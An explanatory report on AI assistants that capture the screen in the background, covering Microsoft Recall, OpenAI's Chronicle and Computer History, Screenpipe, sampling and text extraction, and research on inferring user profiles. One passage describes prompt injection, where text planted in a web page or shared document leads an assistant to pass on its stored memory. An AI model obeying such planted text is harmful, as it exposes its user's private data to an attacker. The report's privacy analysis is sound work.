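# Periodic Screen Capture for AI Assistants: What It Reveals and How the Data Can Be Exposed

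## What periodic screen capture is and which assistants use it

Periodic screen capture means taking screenshots of a computer in the background to give an AI assistant context about the user's work. The screenshots are taken every few seconds or minutes, or whenever the user does something. A capture is one screenshot, its time and any other data saved with it. Software turns the captures into text, a model summarises the text, and the assistant uses the summaries when the user later asks for help. Microsoft announced Recall, a feature of this kind for Windows, in May 2024. OpenAI released Chronicle, a similar feature for the Mac, in April 2026 and replaced it four months later. Several small companies also sell such tools.

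These tools address a language model's lack of context about the user's work. The model has only its training and its prompt to work from. If someone with a half-written report open types "help me with this section" into a chat window, a colleague at the same desk could help at once, but the model can't tell which section they mean. The user has to paste it in, explain what the report is for and say which figures are settled, and may have to do it all again in the next day's chat.

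The makers of Screenpipe, an independent tool, describe the same gap in their launch note on the site of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. They write that most agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks in many steps, start "every task with partial context". These agents have the prompt and the connected apps, but no record of the meeting where a decision was made or the browser tab from last Tuesday. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the feature's documentation, says the feature is meant to reduce the context that users must restate. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* (2026) gives the example of a user asking about an error message on the screen without copying it into the chat.

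### From the screen to the prompt

Suppose the user is writing the staffing section of an annual report. The draft is on the left half of the screen and a payroll spreadsheet is on the right. A message pops up from a colleague who says the March figure is wrong, followed a minute later by a reminder from a medical clinic.

The software first saves a timestamped picture of everything visible on the screen, so a reminder from a clinic is saved along with the draft the user is writing.

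The system then converts the screen's contents to text, using one or more of three common tools. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the text in an image into machine-readable text, so the words of the draft and the numbers in the spreadsheet become searchable. Accessibility text is the set of labels, window titles and field contents that an operating system exposes to screen readers for blind users, and software can read it without an image. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it could also describe the layout, such as a draft and a spreadsheet side by side.

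In the third stage, inference, a model uses the text from a run of captures to guess what the user was doing. It might write, "The user is drafting the staffing section of the annual report and checking it against payroll. The March figure is in dispute." No single capture contains those sentences. The guess is usually a fair one, but if the spreadsheet was open for an unrelated reason, the summary is wrong and the user may never notice.

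The software then writes the summary to a memory file, a stored text that the assistant can read in later sessions. Chronicle's memory files were in Markdown, which is plain text with light formatting, so users could open and edit them. A summary can easily be kept longer than the capture it describes. While it was running, Chronicle deleted captures older than six hours, but its memory files remained on the computer. Whether the memory file mentions the clinic's reminder depends on what the model put in the summary.

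In the last stage, the software reuses what it has stored. When the user types "help me with this section" the next morning, the software finds the relevant memory and adds it to the prompt, so the model receives roughly the explanation that the user would otherwise have had to type.

Often the memory serves only to locate a better source, such as a file or a conversation in the workplace chat app Slack. When one exists, OpenAI had its assistant use Chronicle to identify it and then read it directly. In the example, the assistant would open the draft and work from the current wording.

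AI Productivity's *Littlebird Watches Your Screen So AI Can Skip the Prompts*, a short notice about another independent tool, raises a common doubt about how good context from the screen can be. Reading the screen takes no setup, but it captures only what was visible, while a direct connection to Slack or Google Docs gives a fuller account of the work. An assistant can partly overcome this limit by using the screen record to find a file and then opening it, if it has access. But if knowing which file to open is enough for many requests, there is less reason to keep a detailed record of everything else on the screen.

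### The main systems

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computer with a chip that can run AI models locally. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* presented Recall as a solution to the common problem of finding something again after seeing it. Recall would save snapshots of the screen, and the user could scroll back through them or describe the item in ordinary words, which Microsoft likened to "having photographic memory". Recall therefore started out as a search tool for a person, whereas Chronicle supplied context to an assistant. Both keep much the same record, and most of the ways the data can be exposed are also similar.

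Microsoft had planned a preview of Recall for 18 June 2024. Before then, critics showed that a simple script could copy the stored data, and Microsoft held the feature back for more testing. It relaunched Recall on 25 April 2025 in a gradual rollout, with the European Economic Area to follow later that year. According to Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), the new version was opt-in, encrypted its data and did all its processing on the PC.

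Figures for the benefit are rare, but according to the same announcement, finding a PowerPoint presentation and getting back to work on it can take up to 70% less time with Recall.

Microsoft paid the firm Principled Technologies to run the test, which compared a pre-release version of Recall with manual searching on a Windows 10 PC. "Up to" refers to the best result, and manual searching on an older system is a weak baseline. The test measured only search, so it doesn't show whether a screen record improves an assistant's answers.

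Recall's future is unsettled. Early in 2026, Windows Central's *Microsoft is reevaluating its AI efforts on Windows 11* cited unnamed sources who said that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea. In July 2026, Recall was still available, but only on Copilot+ PCs and labeled "preview". According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, each person with an account on the PC must opt in separately. In October, TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reported that Microsoft was testing an app called Context Vault. It offers a similar AI-powered search but takes no automatic screenshots. Users install it from the Microsoft Store and add the content by hand.

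OpenAI launched Chronicle on 20 April 2026 as an add-on to the memory feature of Codex, its coding agent. It was a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on Macs, except in the EU, the UK and Switzerland. Background agents summarised the screen captures on OpenAI's servers, which quickly used up the subscriber's allowance.

OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History in mid-August 2026, less than four months after Chronicle launched. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI calls Computer History a rebuilt system rather than a simple change of name. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) explains that the new feature records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts, switches between apps, and accessibility text instead of taking screenshots. The user sees a timeline of summaries, some with a suggestion for automating recurring work. OpenAI said that the new design uses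 fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and gives users more control over their privacy. Press coverage was more critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, mentioned the recorded typing and the unencrypted memory files in the headline.

Computer History uses text from the accessibility system instead of screenshots, so it is not strictly screen capture. It is included here because it serves the same purpose as the others and processes its data in the same later stages, and because that text can contain much of what a screenshot would show. At launch, it was off by default and available on the Mac to ChatGPT Pro, Business and Enterprise users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

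Among the independent tools, Screenpipe records the most. According to its project description, it is a "source-available" application, meaning anyone can read its code, and it continuously captures both screen and audio and stores the data on the user's device. Toolradar (2026), a software comparison site, checked its prices in November 2026 and found a free tier for macOS, Windows and Linux, with paid plans from $21 a month. Even the free tier lets users share selected context with Claude, Codex and other AI tools. Although Screenpipe stores its recordings locally, whatever the user shares with a model on a company's servers leaves the computer.

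Littlebird reads the active window on a Mac and, by contrast, stores the data, encrypted, on Amazon's cloud servers. AI Productivity described it as free, with a Windows version in development. It offers chat about past work, meeting notes and scheduled digests of the user's activity. DoneThat is a narrower tool for time tracking. Its founder built it for people who found manual timers too much work and existing automatic trackers too inaccurate, and launched it as a paid product with a 14-day trial.

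### Other ways a screenshot reaches a model

OpenAI's Mac app now has three features that can pass screen contents to a model, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* distinguishes them. Computer Use is an agent that operates the Mac for the user. An Appshot is a picture of the frontmost window, plus any text the app makes available, which the user attaches to a chat by pressing both Command keys. Computer History recalls earlier work.

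They differ in who decides when the screen is recorded. With an Appshot, the user picks the window and can look it over first. An agent that operates a device takes screenshots throughout a task because it needs them to find the next button, but the user has set that task, and the task ends. Passive capture has no such limits. It runs while the user works, shops, reads the news or answers a friend, and it captures whatever is on the screen.

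The operating system's warnings don't help much in telling these features apart. Chronicle needed the Mac's Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, and Computer Use needs the same two. Computer History doesn't need the Screen Recording permission, although it records activity all day.

Research on agents is still useful for judging passive capture, because both carry a risk of incidental exposure. This happens when the model receives private content that was on the screen but irrelevant to the task, like the clinic's reminder. Researchers can use experiments with agents to measure how much a model extracts from such a screenshot, or how readily it follows malicious text in one, but not how much private material builds up over months of background recording. That is likely to be much more than a single task would expose.

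### Who might obtain the data

Four parties could end up with some of this material, and they would get it at different stages.

The model provider is the company whose servers run the model that processes the captures. OpenAI received screenshots and extracted text under Chronicle, and it receives interaction events under Computer History. Microsoft says it receives no Recall snapshots because the analysis happens on the PC. When a provider does receive data, the risk of exposure depends heavily on retention, meaning how long the provider keeps the data.

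Malware, or another person with access to the computer, can try to access the stored record. An infostealer is malware that searches a computer for valuable data, such as passwords, and sends it to an attacker. A folder of memory files would make that search much shorter because the summaries already identify what the user was working on and with whom. OpenAI warned Chronicle users that other programs on the computer could open both the captures and the memories. Recall uses encryption and a fingerprint or face check to restrict access.

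An attacker who controls something on the screen does not need to break into the computer. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker puts text in a web page, an email or a shared document, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. OpenAI gave the example of a site with malicious instructions that Codex might follow after the user had just browsed there. If the assistant can also send messages or open web addresses, such an instruction could direct it to pass on what it has in memory.

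Discussions of malware tend to leave out employers, who buy these tools for their staff. Screenpipe has a plan at $42 a month for each employee, and Computer History is open to company accounts. Tarre reports that an administrator can allow Computer History for selected roles but can't switch it on for anyone, since each employee has to opt in. This lets employees decide whether to start recording, but it is less clear what protects the record afterwards, when the memory files are stored unencrypted on a laptop that the company owns and manages.

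## How the screen is sampled and turned into text

What any of these parties can obtain depends first on how often the software records the screen. The simplest method is a timer. Microsoft initially described Recall as taking a snapshot every five seconds if the screen had changed since the last one. Over an eight-hour working day, a five-second timer takes up to 5,760 snapshots, while a five-minute timer takes 96.

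The time needed to run screenshots through a model limits the sampling rate more than disk space does. Screenpipe puts a compressed screenshot at about 80 KB, so 5,760 of them would fill only roughly 460 MB. *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2025) describes InvisibleMentor, a research system that analyses recordings of people using Excel and suggests faster ways of working. Processing one hour of video took 6 minutes with a frame every five seconds and nearly 41 minutes with a frame every second. At the faster rate, an eight-hour day would need about five and a half hours of processing. Splitting the recording into three parts and processing them in parallel cut the 6 minutes to about 2.

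Yan and colleagues chose a five-second interval after testing one, five and ten seconds on that recording of themselves doing three spreadsheet tasks. At one second, the model kept reporting the same action, because a typical action lasts several seconds. At ten seconds, it often missed pop-up messages and quick double-clicks. An hour of Excel use is weak evidence for a general rule, but simple probability gives the same trade-off between repeated reports and missed events.

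### What a timer misses

Suppose an item stays on the screen for *d* seconds and the software takes a capture every *T* seconds. The item can appear at any point in the timer's cycle, so the wait until the next capture is equally likely to be any length from zero to *T*. The software catches the item if that wait is shorter than *d*. When *d* is less than *T*, the chance is *d*/*T*. When *d* is as long as *T* or longer, a capture is certain. Both cases fit in one expression:

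chance of at least one capture = min(1, *d*/*T*)

If the user opens a bank page for 30 seconds, a tool that captures the screen every five seconds will record the page six times, while one that captures it every five minutes has a 10% chance (30/300) of recording it.

People go back to the same pages, which raises the chance of a capture. If the user opens the bank page 20 times over a few weeks, the chance that the timer misses every visit is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one capture is 88%. The table applies the same formula to three intervals and adds a notification that disappears after three seconds.

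| Interval | Captures in eight hours | Chance of catching a 3-second notification | Chance of catching a 30-second view | Chance of catching at least one of twenty 30-second views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5,760 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 minute | 480 | 5% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 1% | 10% | 88% |

The last column assumes that the views are independent, meaning that capturing one doesn't change the chance of capturing the next. This is a fair approximation for someone who opens a page at irregular times over several weeks. It would fail for a page that opens automatically every hour on the hour, on a computer that captures the screen at exact five-minute marks. Every view would then fall at the same point in the timer's cycle, so the computer would capture all of them or none, and the chance of capturing at least one would stay at 10%.

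Bunching instead raises the chance that at least one view is captured. Ten separate 30-second views within one five-minute cycle fill the whole cycle, so one of them must coincide with a capture. People tend to return to a page several times while working with it, so for most users 88% is probably an underestimate.

A long interval therefore does little to protect a secret that the user looks at regularly. It does help with one-off views, since a five-minute timer misses nine in ten brief glances. But a single capture can expose an account balance or a diagnosis, whereas an assistant usually needs a sequence of captures to work out what the user is doing, and a long interval loses most of that context. Suppose the user reads an error message, looks it up in the documentation and changes a setting, spending 30 seconds on each. A five-minute timer can catch at most one of these steps, and the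 assistant cannot link it to the others.

### Capture triggered by activity

Screen captures can be taken on a timer or when the user does something, and Screenpipe's documentation describes both designs. The timer-based version takes one frame per second from each monitor by default, or one every two seconds on a Mac. The event-based version detects events such as a click or a switch to another app, then waits 200 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the type of event, so that a burst of clicks doesn't produce a burst of screenshots. It then takes a screenshot, reads the text of the window in use, and saves both with the app's name, the window title and the type of event.

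An event-based tool will almost certainly record a 30-second view of a bank page, which a five-minute timer would miss nine times out of ten. Opening the page involves a click or a switch of window, and that action triggers a capture however soon the user closes the page. Such a tool could take far fewer pictures in a day than a five-second timer and still catch more of the user's quick glances at private material.

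Event-triggered capture misses anything that happens while the user isn't using the keyboard or mouse, such as a clinic's reminder that appears and vanishes while the user is reading, a video, or an error at the end of a long calculation. A capture taken half a second after a click may also show a page that is still loading. The small open-source tool *framewatch 0.4.1*, which records a single window for AI coding agents, addresses some of these problems by watching for changes in the picture itself. It saves a frame when the window settles after a burst of change, and when a busy indicator such as a spinning wheel starts or stops.

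Recall now combines the two methods. According to Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall*, it saves a snapshot every few seconds and also when the content of the active window changes. In its guide for administrators, Microsoft says only that Recall takes snapshots "periodically" while the screen is changing. Microsoft no longer specifies a five-second interval in these descriptions, so 5,760 indicates only the rough scale of a day's record.

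### Dropping near-identical frames

Many of the images captured on a frequent timer are identical or nearly identical. Someone typing a paragraph changes only a few hundred pixels between captures, but a vision-language model has to process each image in full. Recall's check for changes removes exact repeats, and other systems also drop nearly identical frames.

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing which screenshots to keep. Its system, Coco, is a research assistant that observes the desktop and offers help unprompted. Coco groups screenshots into short batches and always keeps the first and last of each batch. For every frame in between, it averages the squared differences in the pixels' red, green and blue values between that frame and the last one it kept. If the average exceeds a set threshold, Coco keeps the frame. If not, it drops the frame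 but attaches the user's clicks and keystrokes from that moment to the next frame it keeps, so the model still receives a full list of actions.

Comparing each new frame with the last one kept, rather than the one just before it, catches slow changes. If a paragraph grows by a few letters per frame, consecutive frames never differ much, but the difference from the last kept frame increases until it crosses the threshold.

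The threshold in the main efficiency test was 8,000. On a colour scale of 0 to 255, a pixel that flips from white to black scores 255 squared, or 65,025, so about 12% of the screen would have to flip completely before Coco kept an extra frame. Shao and colleagues used a threshold of 2,000, or about 3% of the screen, to build a separate set of test data. A notification in the corner of a large monitor may cover only a percent or two, so Coco would probably drop the frames showing it unless one was the first or last in a batch. This would leave out the clinic's reminder, but also the colleague's message about the March figure, because the rule measures only how much of the picture has changed.

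Shao and colleagues used frame selection to make the model respond faster. A language model stores intermediate results for the input it has already processed, and can reuse them when the next request begins with the same material. On a computer with limited memory, redundant images push these stored results out. The team recorded 30 minutes of one author's computer use, cut it into 15-second windows, merged windows with almost no activity into the next, and replayed the resulting 80 requests with and without frame selection. With frame selection, the rate of reuse rose from 26.7% to 45.2% on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for running AI models, and from 27.1% to 45.2% on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The model also began its answers more than 1.7 times sooner.

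The gain in daily use is harder to judge. The replayed requests left out the stored memories and learned preferences that Coco normally adds to each prompt. When Shao and colleagues profiled one person's real use with these included, the rate of reuse was only 28% to 29%, even with frame selection. They give no figure for real use without frame selection, and they did not measure how often the dropped frames contained something the assistant needed.

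This kind of selection doesn't do much for privacy either. If the user leaves a bank statement open for ten minutes, the software can discard over a hundred nearly identical pictures of it, but the one it keeps still shows the balance.

### Reading the text in an image

Optical character recognition (OCR) is the oldest way to extract text from the captured frames. It works on anything legible, including text in scanned letters, photographs and paused videos, and needs no support from the app displaying it. Screenpipe can run OCR on the user's computer with the engines built into macOS and Windows or with the free program Tesseract. According to Screenpipe, this takes 100 to 500 milliseconds per screenshot.

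But OCR recovers only the words on a screen, not what they are for. From the screen with the annual report on the left and the payroll spreadsheet on the right, it would return a page of prose and a column of numbers. It would not show that the user had just changed the March figure, or that a red outline around a cell marked an error. This is often good enough for a search tool, because the user remembers a word and wants to find the screen where it appeared. An assistant that has to understand the work also needs details like the edit and the error.

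A vision-language model can supply some of that because it processes the layout, the charts and the highlighted cell along with the words. Given several frames in order, it can also infer what the user did between them. InvisibleMentor has no access to Excel's internal logs and relies entirely on screenshots, which it takes every five seconds and sends to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in batches of 20. The model returns a list of actions, such as editing a formula or switching sheets, along with the contents of the spreadsheet at each point. GPT-4.1 then analyzes that list as text to find inefficient habits.

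To test the first step, Yan and colleagues used recordings of 25 sessions in which people worked through 14 short Excel tasks, such as inserting a row or renaming a sheet. They cropped the task instructions out of the video so that the model couldn't read the answers, and compared the model's list of actions with what each person had done. The average F1 score was 90.5%. F1 combines the share of reported actions that took place with the share of real actions that the model reported. A second rater gave almost the same result, 90.4%, but that rater was GPT-4.1 itself, so its agreement adds little evidence.

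The miss rate varied widely between actions. The model missed bold text in 58.3% of the sessions where someone had applied it, and a change of font colour in 35.7%. It missed a resized column in 18.8%, a new workbook in 17.4%, an added row in 13.0% and a renamed sheet in 5.0%. Yan and colleagues attribute the misses to the gaps between frames and the subtlety of some changes on the screen.

The two causes have different remedies. A bold cell stays bold, so it also appears in the next frame, and a newer model with sharper vision might well notice it. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its scores probably understate what current models can do. But if the user selects a cell and moves on within two seconds, the selection may not appear in any screenshot, and then a better model wouldn't help.

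The test conditions were also easy, since each workbook had two sheets with 6 to 12 rows and everything happened in one well-known program. On an ordinary desktop, with a dozen windows and frequent interruptions, the score could be much lower. InvisibleMentor users also couldn't correct a misread action, and Yan and colleagues warn that such errors can lead to explanations that don't match what the person did.

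Even so, the reconstruction was good enough for people to find the resulting advice useful. In a separate study, 20 regular spreadsheet users completed a longer data task and then compared suggestions from InvisibleMentor and Excel Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant for spreadsheets. They rated InvisibleMentor's suggestions as easier to understand and more relevant to what they had just done. Getting them also took less effort because nobody had to write a prompt. The participants trusted the two tools about equally on privacy, but the researchers had supplied the data and the recording covered only the shared window. People whose own email was on the screen might have answered differently.

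### Accessibility text and Computer History

OCR and image description both derive text from pixels. Accessibility text skips that step because the app already has the words as characters. It also keeps some of the structure that OCR loses, such as whether text is a window title, a button or a field the user is filling in.

In its release note *100x less resource usage, 100% data accuracy*, Screenpipe argues for reading accessibility text instead of using OCR. The accuracy claim is fair in a narrow sense, because software that receives the characters directly can't mistake an 8 for a B. The resource saving is less clear. By Screenpipe's own timings, reading accessibility text takes 10 to 50 milliseconds on a Mac, about a tenth of the time for OCR, but 200 to 500 milliseconds on Windows, which is no faster than OCR. These timings neither support nor disprove a hundredfold saving, because they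 measure speed rather than processor load.

The main weakness is that the software gets only what each app exposes. Some apps draw their windows directly with the graphics chip and expose little or nothing, and images and video have no text to pass on. Screenpipe falls back on OCR in these cases. Cua, which makes a tool for agents that operate a device, documents another gap. On a Mac, windows built with Apple's SwiftUI toolkit lose their accessibility information when they are on a virtual desktop that isn't in view. This is inconvenient for an agent working in the background, but it should matter less for passive capture, which mostly involves the window the user is looking at.

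OpenAI's Computer History records accessibility text instead of pictures of the screen. According to *Dear diary*, a guide from the security company Kaspersky, the feature records window titles, blocks of text, image captions in the browser, text the user types into a field, and the names of the buttons and menus the user clicks. When the user watches a video, it records the title, site name and description, but nothing from the video itself. When the user looks through a folder of photos, it records the file and folder names. It never records audio, and a video call leaves only the title of the meeting window unless live captions are on. It doesn't read password fields that show dots instead of letters, and OpenAI has said that the feature ignores private browsing windows.

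This reduces what the record can reveal about photographs and video, but it makes little difference for written material, such as an email, a chat message or a medical letter in the browser.

Sources disagree about whether the feature records typing word for word. Kaspersky says it picks up text in a field as the user types, and Constantin likewise reports that it logs keystrokes. The developer guide *Computer History* (2026) describes typing as "summarised structurally, not verbatim". Both accounts may be accurate for different stages. The guide's example of a finished memory file mentions which source file the user edited and for how long, but not the words typed, whereas Kaspersky is describing the raw events that OpenAI's model later summarises. If so, the raw log could contain a sentence that the user typed and deleted without sending. A screenshot tool would have that sentence only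 if it captured the screen before the user deleted it.

The raw log also grows quickly. Kaspersky cites a forensic test in which two hours of normal computer use produced around 3,500 events, or about one every two seconds. It links the figure to a post on X by Renzon Cruz (r3nzsec), a digital forensics specialist. Kaspersky does not mention which apps were open or how much typing the test involved, so the figure is only a rough indication. A five-second timer would take at most 1,440 captures over the same two hours, but each capture shows the whole screen, while an event may record only a click on a named button.

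## How a task and a profile of the user are inferred

The text taken from a screen shows which windows were open and what was in them. A model has to guess from this text that, for example, "the user is preparing for a friend's wedding". *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented design for this step, a research system called the General User Model (GUM). GUM stores its guesses as propositions, plain-language statements about the user that each have a confidence score.

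Propositions can describe what the user is currently doing, lasting facts about them, or their motives and feelings. GUM inferred that one participant worked for a particular company and was unhappy with the job. The participant marked both as correct, but the unhappiness had to be inferred from behaviour, whereas an employer's name appears on the screen all day.

### From a wedding invitation to a proposition

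Suppose the user opens a wedding invitation from a friend, as one of the researchers did. GUM takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. Qwen 2.5 VL, a vision-language model, then writes a transcript that lists the app, window title, open tabs and on-screen text, and separately describes what the user did over up to ten recent frames.

Meta's Llama 3.3 handles the remaining steps. It is a text-only model, so it can't check the transcript against the screenshot. One sample transcript describes a researcher designing a mockup of an app, with cards reading "Suit Rentals in Chicago" and "Flights to Chicago". If Qwen had left out the word "mockup", Llama could easily have mistaken the cards for travel plans.

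After a privacy filter has checked the transcript, Llama writes a short explanation of how it relates to the user, then the proposition. Shaikh and colleagues ask for the explanation first because this tends to improve a model's answers and lets the user see later where a proposition came from. Llama writes two propositions from the invitation: the user is invited to a friend's wedding (confidence 1.0), and the user needs to buy or rent a suit for it (confidence 0.4).

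The invitation is on the screen, so the first proposition is false only if the model has misread something. The user needs a suit only if they are going, the dress code calls for one, and they don't already own one, and the screen shows none of these things. In a related example, GUM gives 0.8 to the user going to the wedding and 0.6 to the user having no suitable formal wear. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and uncertainty about the dress code would lower it further. Even without independence, the chance of both could not exceed 0.6. A score of 0.4 is therefore reasonable.

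Instead of doing this calculation, GUM has Llama rate from 1 to 10 how much evidence supports the proposition, and the software rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. Under the prompt's instructions, Llama should be conservative, since the user may have glanced at an app for only a second, and should reserve scores of about 8 and above for explicit evidence that the user was actively engaged with the content. Shaikh and colleagues could have used the probabilities that the model assigns internally to its own words, but these tend to be overconfident.

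So the score measures how strongly the evidence supports the proposition, which is not quite the same as the chance that the proposition is true. A correct guess from weak evidence gets a low score by design.

### Finding related propositions

GUM has to compare each new proposition with those it already holds. For the wedding, the useful ones might be that the user has no formal clothes and is on a tight budget. The search starts with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. GUM then reduces each proposition's relevance according to its age:

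adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−*α* × *k* × age)

Here *k* is 2, age is in days, and *α* is a decay score that Llama assigns to each proposition because some go out of date sooner than others. "User is eating ice cream" is soon false, while "User is Ph.D. student" may hold for years.

Shaikh and colleagues' formula contradicts their description of the score. They give the proposition about the PhD student a factor of 1.0 and say that it decays slowly. They give 0.6 to "Author is debugging a memory leak", a problem that might be over by evening. In the formula, however, the proposition with the factor of 1.0 decays faster.

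| Age of proposition | Relevance left for the memory leak (*α* = 0.6) | Relevance left for the PhD student (*α* = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 74% | 61% |
| 1 day | 30% | 14% |
| 7 days | 0.02% | under 0.0001% |

If both propositions started with a relevance of 10, the memory leak would score 3.0 a day later and the PhD student only 1.4.

The appendix doesn't settle the matter, because it omits the prompt for scoring a proposition's decay, though it includes those for scoring confidence and comparing propositions. Its prompt for rating suggestions made by Gumbo, an assistant built on GUM, defines a decay of 1 as "immediately obsolete" and 10 as "remains useful long-term", which agrees with the prose. GUM's software documentation, the *Models API Reference*, lists a whole-number "decay factor" for each proposition, with no explanation of what a high value means.

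The prose and the suggestion prompt make it more likely that a high score was meant to mark something lasting, and that the printed formula is missing a step that reverses the score. Even with that step, a stable fact would soon drop out of the search results unless new observations kept renewing it, though it would stay in the database. With *k* at 2, an *α* of just 0.1 halves a proposition's relevance every three and a half days and leaves about 0.25% of it after a month.

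GUM also tries to avoid returning the same fact several times. It picks propositions one by one, and each time chooses the one with the highest value of

0.5 × adjusted relevance − 0.5 × similarity to the closest proposition already picked

If GUM has already picked "User is likely going to friend's wedding in Chicago", the invitation might have a relevance of 0.9 but a similarity of 0.8, which gives a score of 0.05. The tight budget might have a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.1, which gives 0.30, so GUM picks the budget. Llama then labels each result as nearly the same as the new proposition, similar, or unrelated. Depending on the label, GUM skips the new proposition, revises the old one, or adds the new one to the store.

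### Revising a proposition

If the user later opened a receipt for a rented suit, GUM could revise its guess that they needed one. Llama would receive the old and new propositions, with the observations and explanations behind them, and write a replacement with new confidence and decay scores.

Shaikh and colleagues illustrate revision with one researcher's interest in ice cream. GUM had stored, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that the user periodically viewed ice cream recipes while writing. It then inferred, also with a confidence of 6, that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised proposition was "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

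That is a big jump in confidence. If a claim starts at 50%, two independent pieces of evidence that would each raise it to 60% alone would together raise it to only about 69%. The new claim is also broader than either of the old ones, because it adds that the user is regularly distracted. The example may be simplified, but it shows how revision can turn two tentative observations into a confident statement about someone's character.

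The decay scores in the same example add to the confusion about decay. The revised proposition describes a lasting habit and has the lowest score, 1, which fits the formula. But the formula should then give the original proposition about a one-off message in a meeting a higher score than the one about periodic recipe viewing, and the scores are 2 for the message and 4 for the recipes.

Revision can also lower a proposition's confidence, even to zero. GUM then leaves the proposition out of search results by default but keeps it in the store so that users can see what the system once inferred. A disproved guess about the user therefore stays on the computer, where someone else might find it.

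### How often the propositions are right

The main test of GUM's accuracy used email, not screenshots. Eighteen people, mostly from a university, each exported the last 200 emails from their primary inbox, and GUM processed each set in order. Each participant then judged whether each of 30 propositions was accurate. Ten came from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions.

Participants judged 76.15% of the full system's propositions accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence score. The version that could neither retrieve nor revise scored 74.41%, and the version that revised without a full search scored 73.28%. These differences are too small to count as an improvement. But when participants compared propositions directly, they preferred the full system's 61.8% of the time, compared with 46.3% and 42.0% for the other two versions.

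The full system's confidence scores were also better, with a Brier score of 0.17 compared with 0.36 for the version without retrieval. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. A confidence of 0.8 gives a squared difference of 0.04 if the proposition is true and 0.64 if it is false.

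A trivial method that gives every proposition a confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25, which is better than the version without retrieval. Giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76, the overall share that were accurate, would score about 0.18. GUM did only slightly better, although it didn't know that share in advance.

Email is also an easier source than the screen. It is already text, with a sender and a date, so the email test didn't require a model to read screenshots and work out what the user did. Shaikh and colleagues tested that step in a smaller study, in which five people ran GUM on their own computers for five days. Participants found 79% of the sampled propositions accurate, about the same as for email, but the Brier score rose to 0.28.

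Shaikh and colleagues describe the propositions in the screen study as calibrated, meaning that their confidence levels match how often they are true. That seems too generous. The propositions had a Brier score of 0.28, where lower is better, and giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. With five participants, though, the margin of error (±0.04) includes 0.25.

In both studies, the confidence scores erred mostly by being too low, as one would expect when the prompt asks for caution. This is the safer error for an assistant that acts on its guesses. It is less reassuring if someone else obtains the profile, because a proposition with a low score may still be true. Shaikh and colleagues noticed that uncomfortably accurate propositions often had lower scores.

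### The present task

Neither GUM study reports accuracy separately for tasks, facts and motives, so evidence on each has to come from other research. For the present task, one source is *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 54 beginners in 120 sessions with programs such as Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. The participants described aloud what they were doing, and the researchers used this commentary to label short segments with one of nine states, including exploring options, frustration and waiting. They then gave eight models the video without the sound.

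The best result was 44.6%, compared with about 11% for random guessing. InvisibleMentor did far better at listing people's actions in Excel. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but it is easier to see what a person did than why. Pressing undo five times looks the same on screen whether the person is confused or comparing two versions of a design.

Each of these recordings also showed only one assigned task. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a test closer to everyday use, in which several goals overlap and some screenshots are irrelevant to all of them.

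Recording the user's input as well as the screen makes it easier to tell what just happened. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) had a model describe three ten-minute recordings of computer use and compared its descriptions with ones written by people. Adding clicks and key presses to the screenshots raised the similarity score from 0.60 to 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1. The input helped most with quick keyboard work, such as a single typed command.

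The same team also tried to predict what people would do next, using a month of phone screenshots from 20 users. Their model, LongNAP, searches a person's past behaviour for similar situations before predicting. In the main test, the researchers trained a separate copy for each user. They found that 17.1% of the predicted action sequences were a good match for what the person then did, as were 26% of the model's most confident predictions.

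"A good match" is a loose standard, since it only requires another language model to rate the similarity at 0.5 or higher. A prediction that the user would scroll through YouTube comments was rated 0.52, although the user was looking at charts from an experiment. Still, a person could do thousands of things next, so random guessing would almost never succeed. LongNAP had clearly learned something about people's habits, but an assistant that acted on its predictions would usually be wrong.

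### Lasting facts

Facts about a person's job or studies are easier to infer because the evidence appears repeatedly. In GUM's screen study, participants confirmed these propositions with little hesitation, and one asked, "What's so special about this? It's just me." The propositions also generally had higher confidence.

Correct facts can still give a lopsided picture of a person. For some people in the email study, GUM focused on their finances, a particular hobby or a recent purchase. It also treated a phishing email as a sign of one participant's real interests. Another participant said, "The emails I get on this account are not representative of my life."

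The screen covers more of a person's life than an inbox does, but work still tends to dominate. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) tested Tempo, a system that infers long-term goals from a week of screenshots. Tempo captured more of the participants' professional activity than their personal activity, so it produced too many goals about work.

A short recording can also make a temporary situation look permanent. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded people for at least four days with a system that infers their motives. One participant was recorded during spring break, and she said several of the system's statements about her described who she was at that moment but not how she saw herself.

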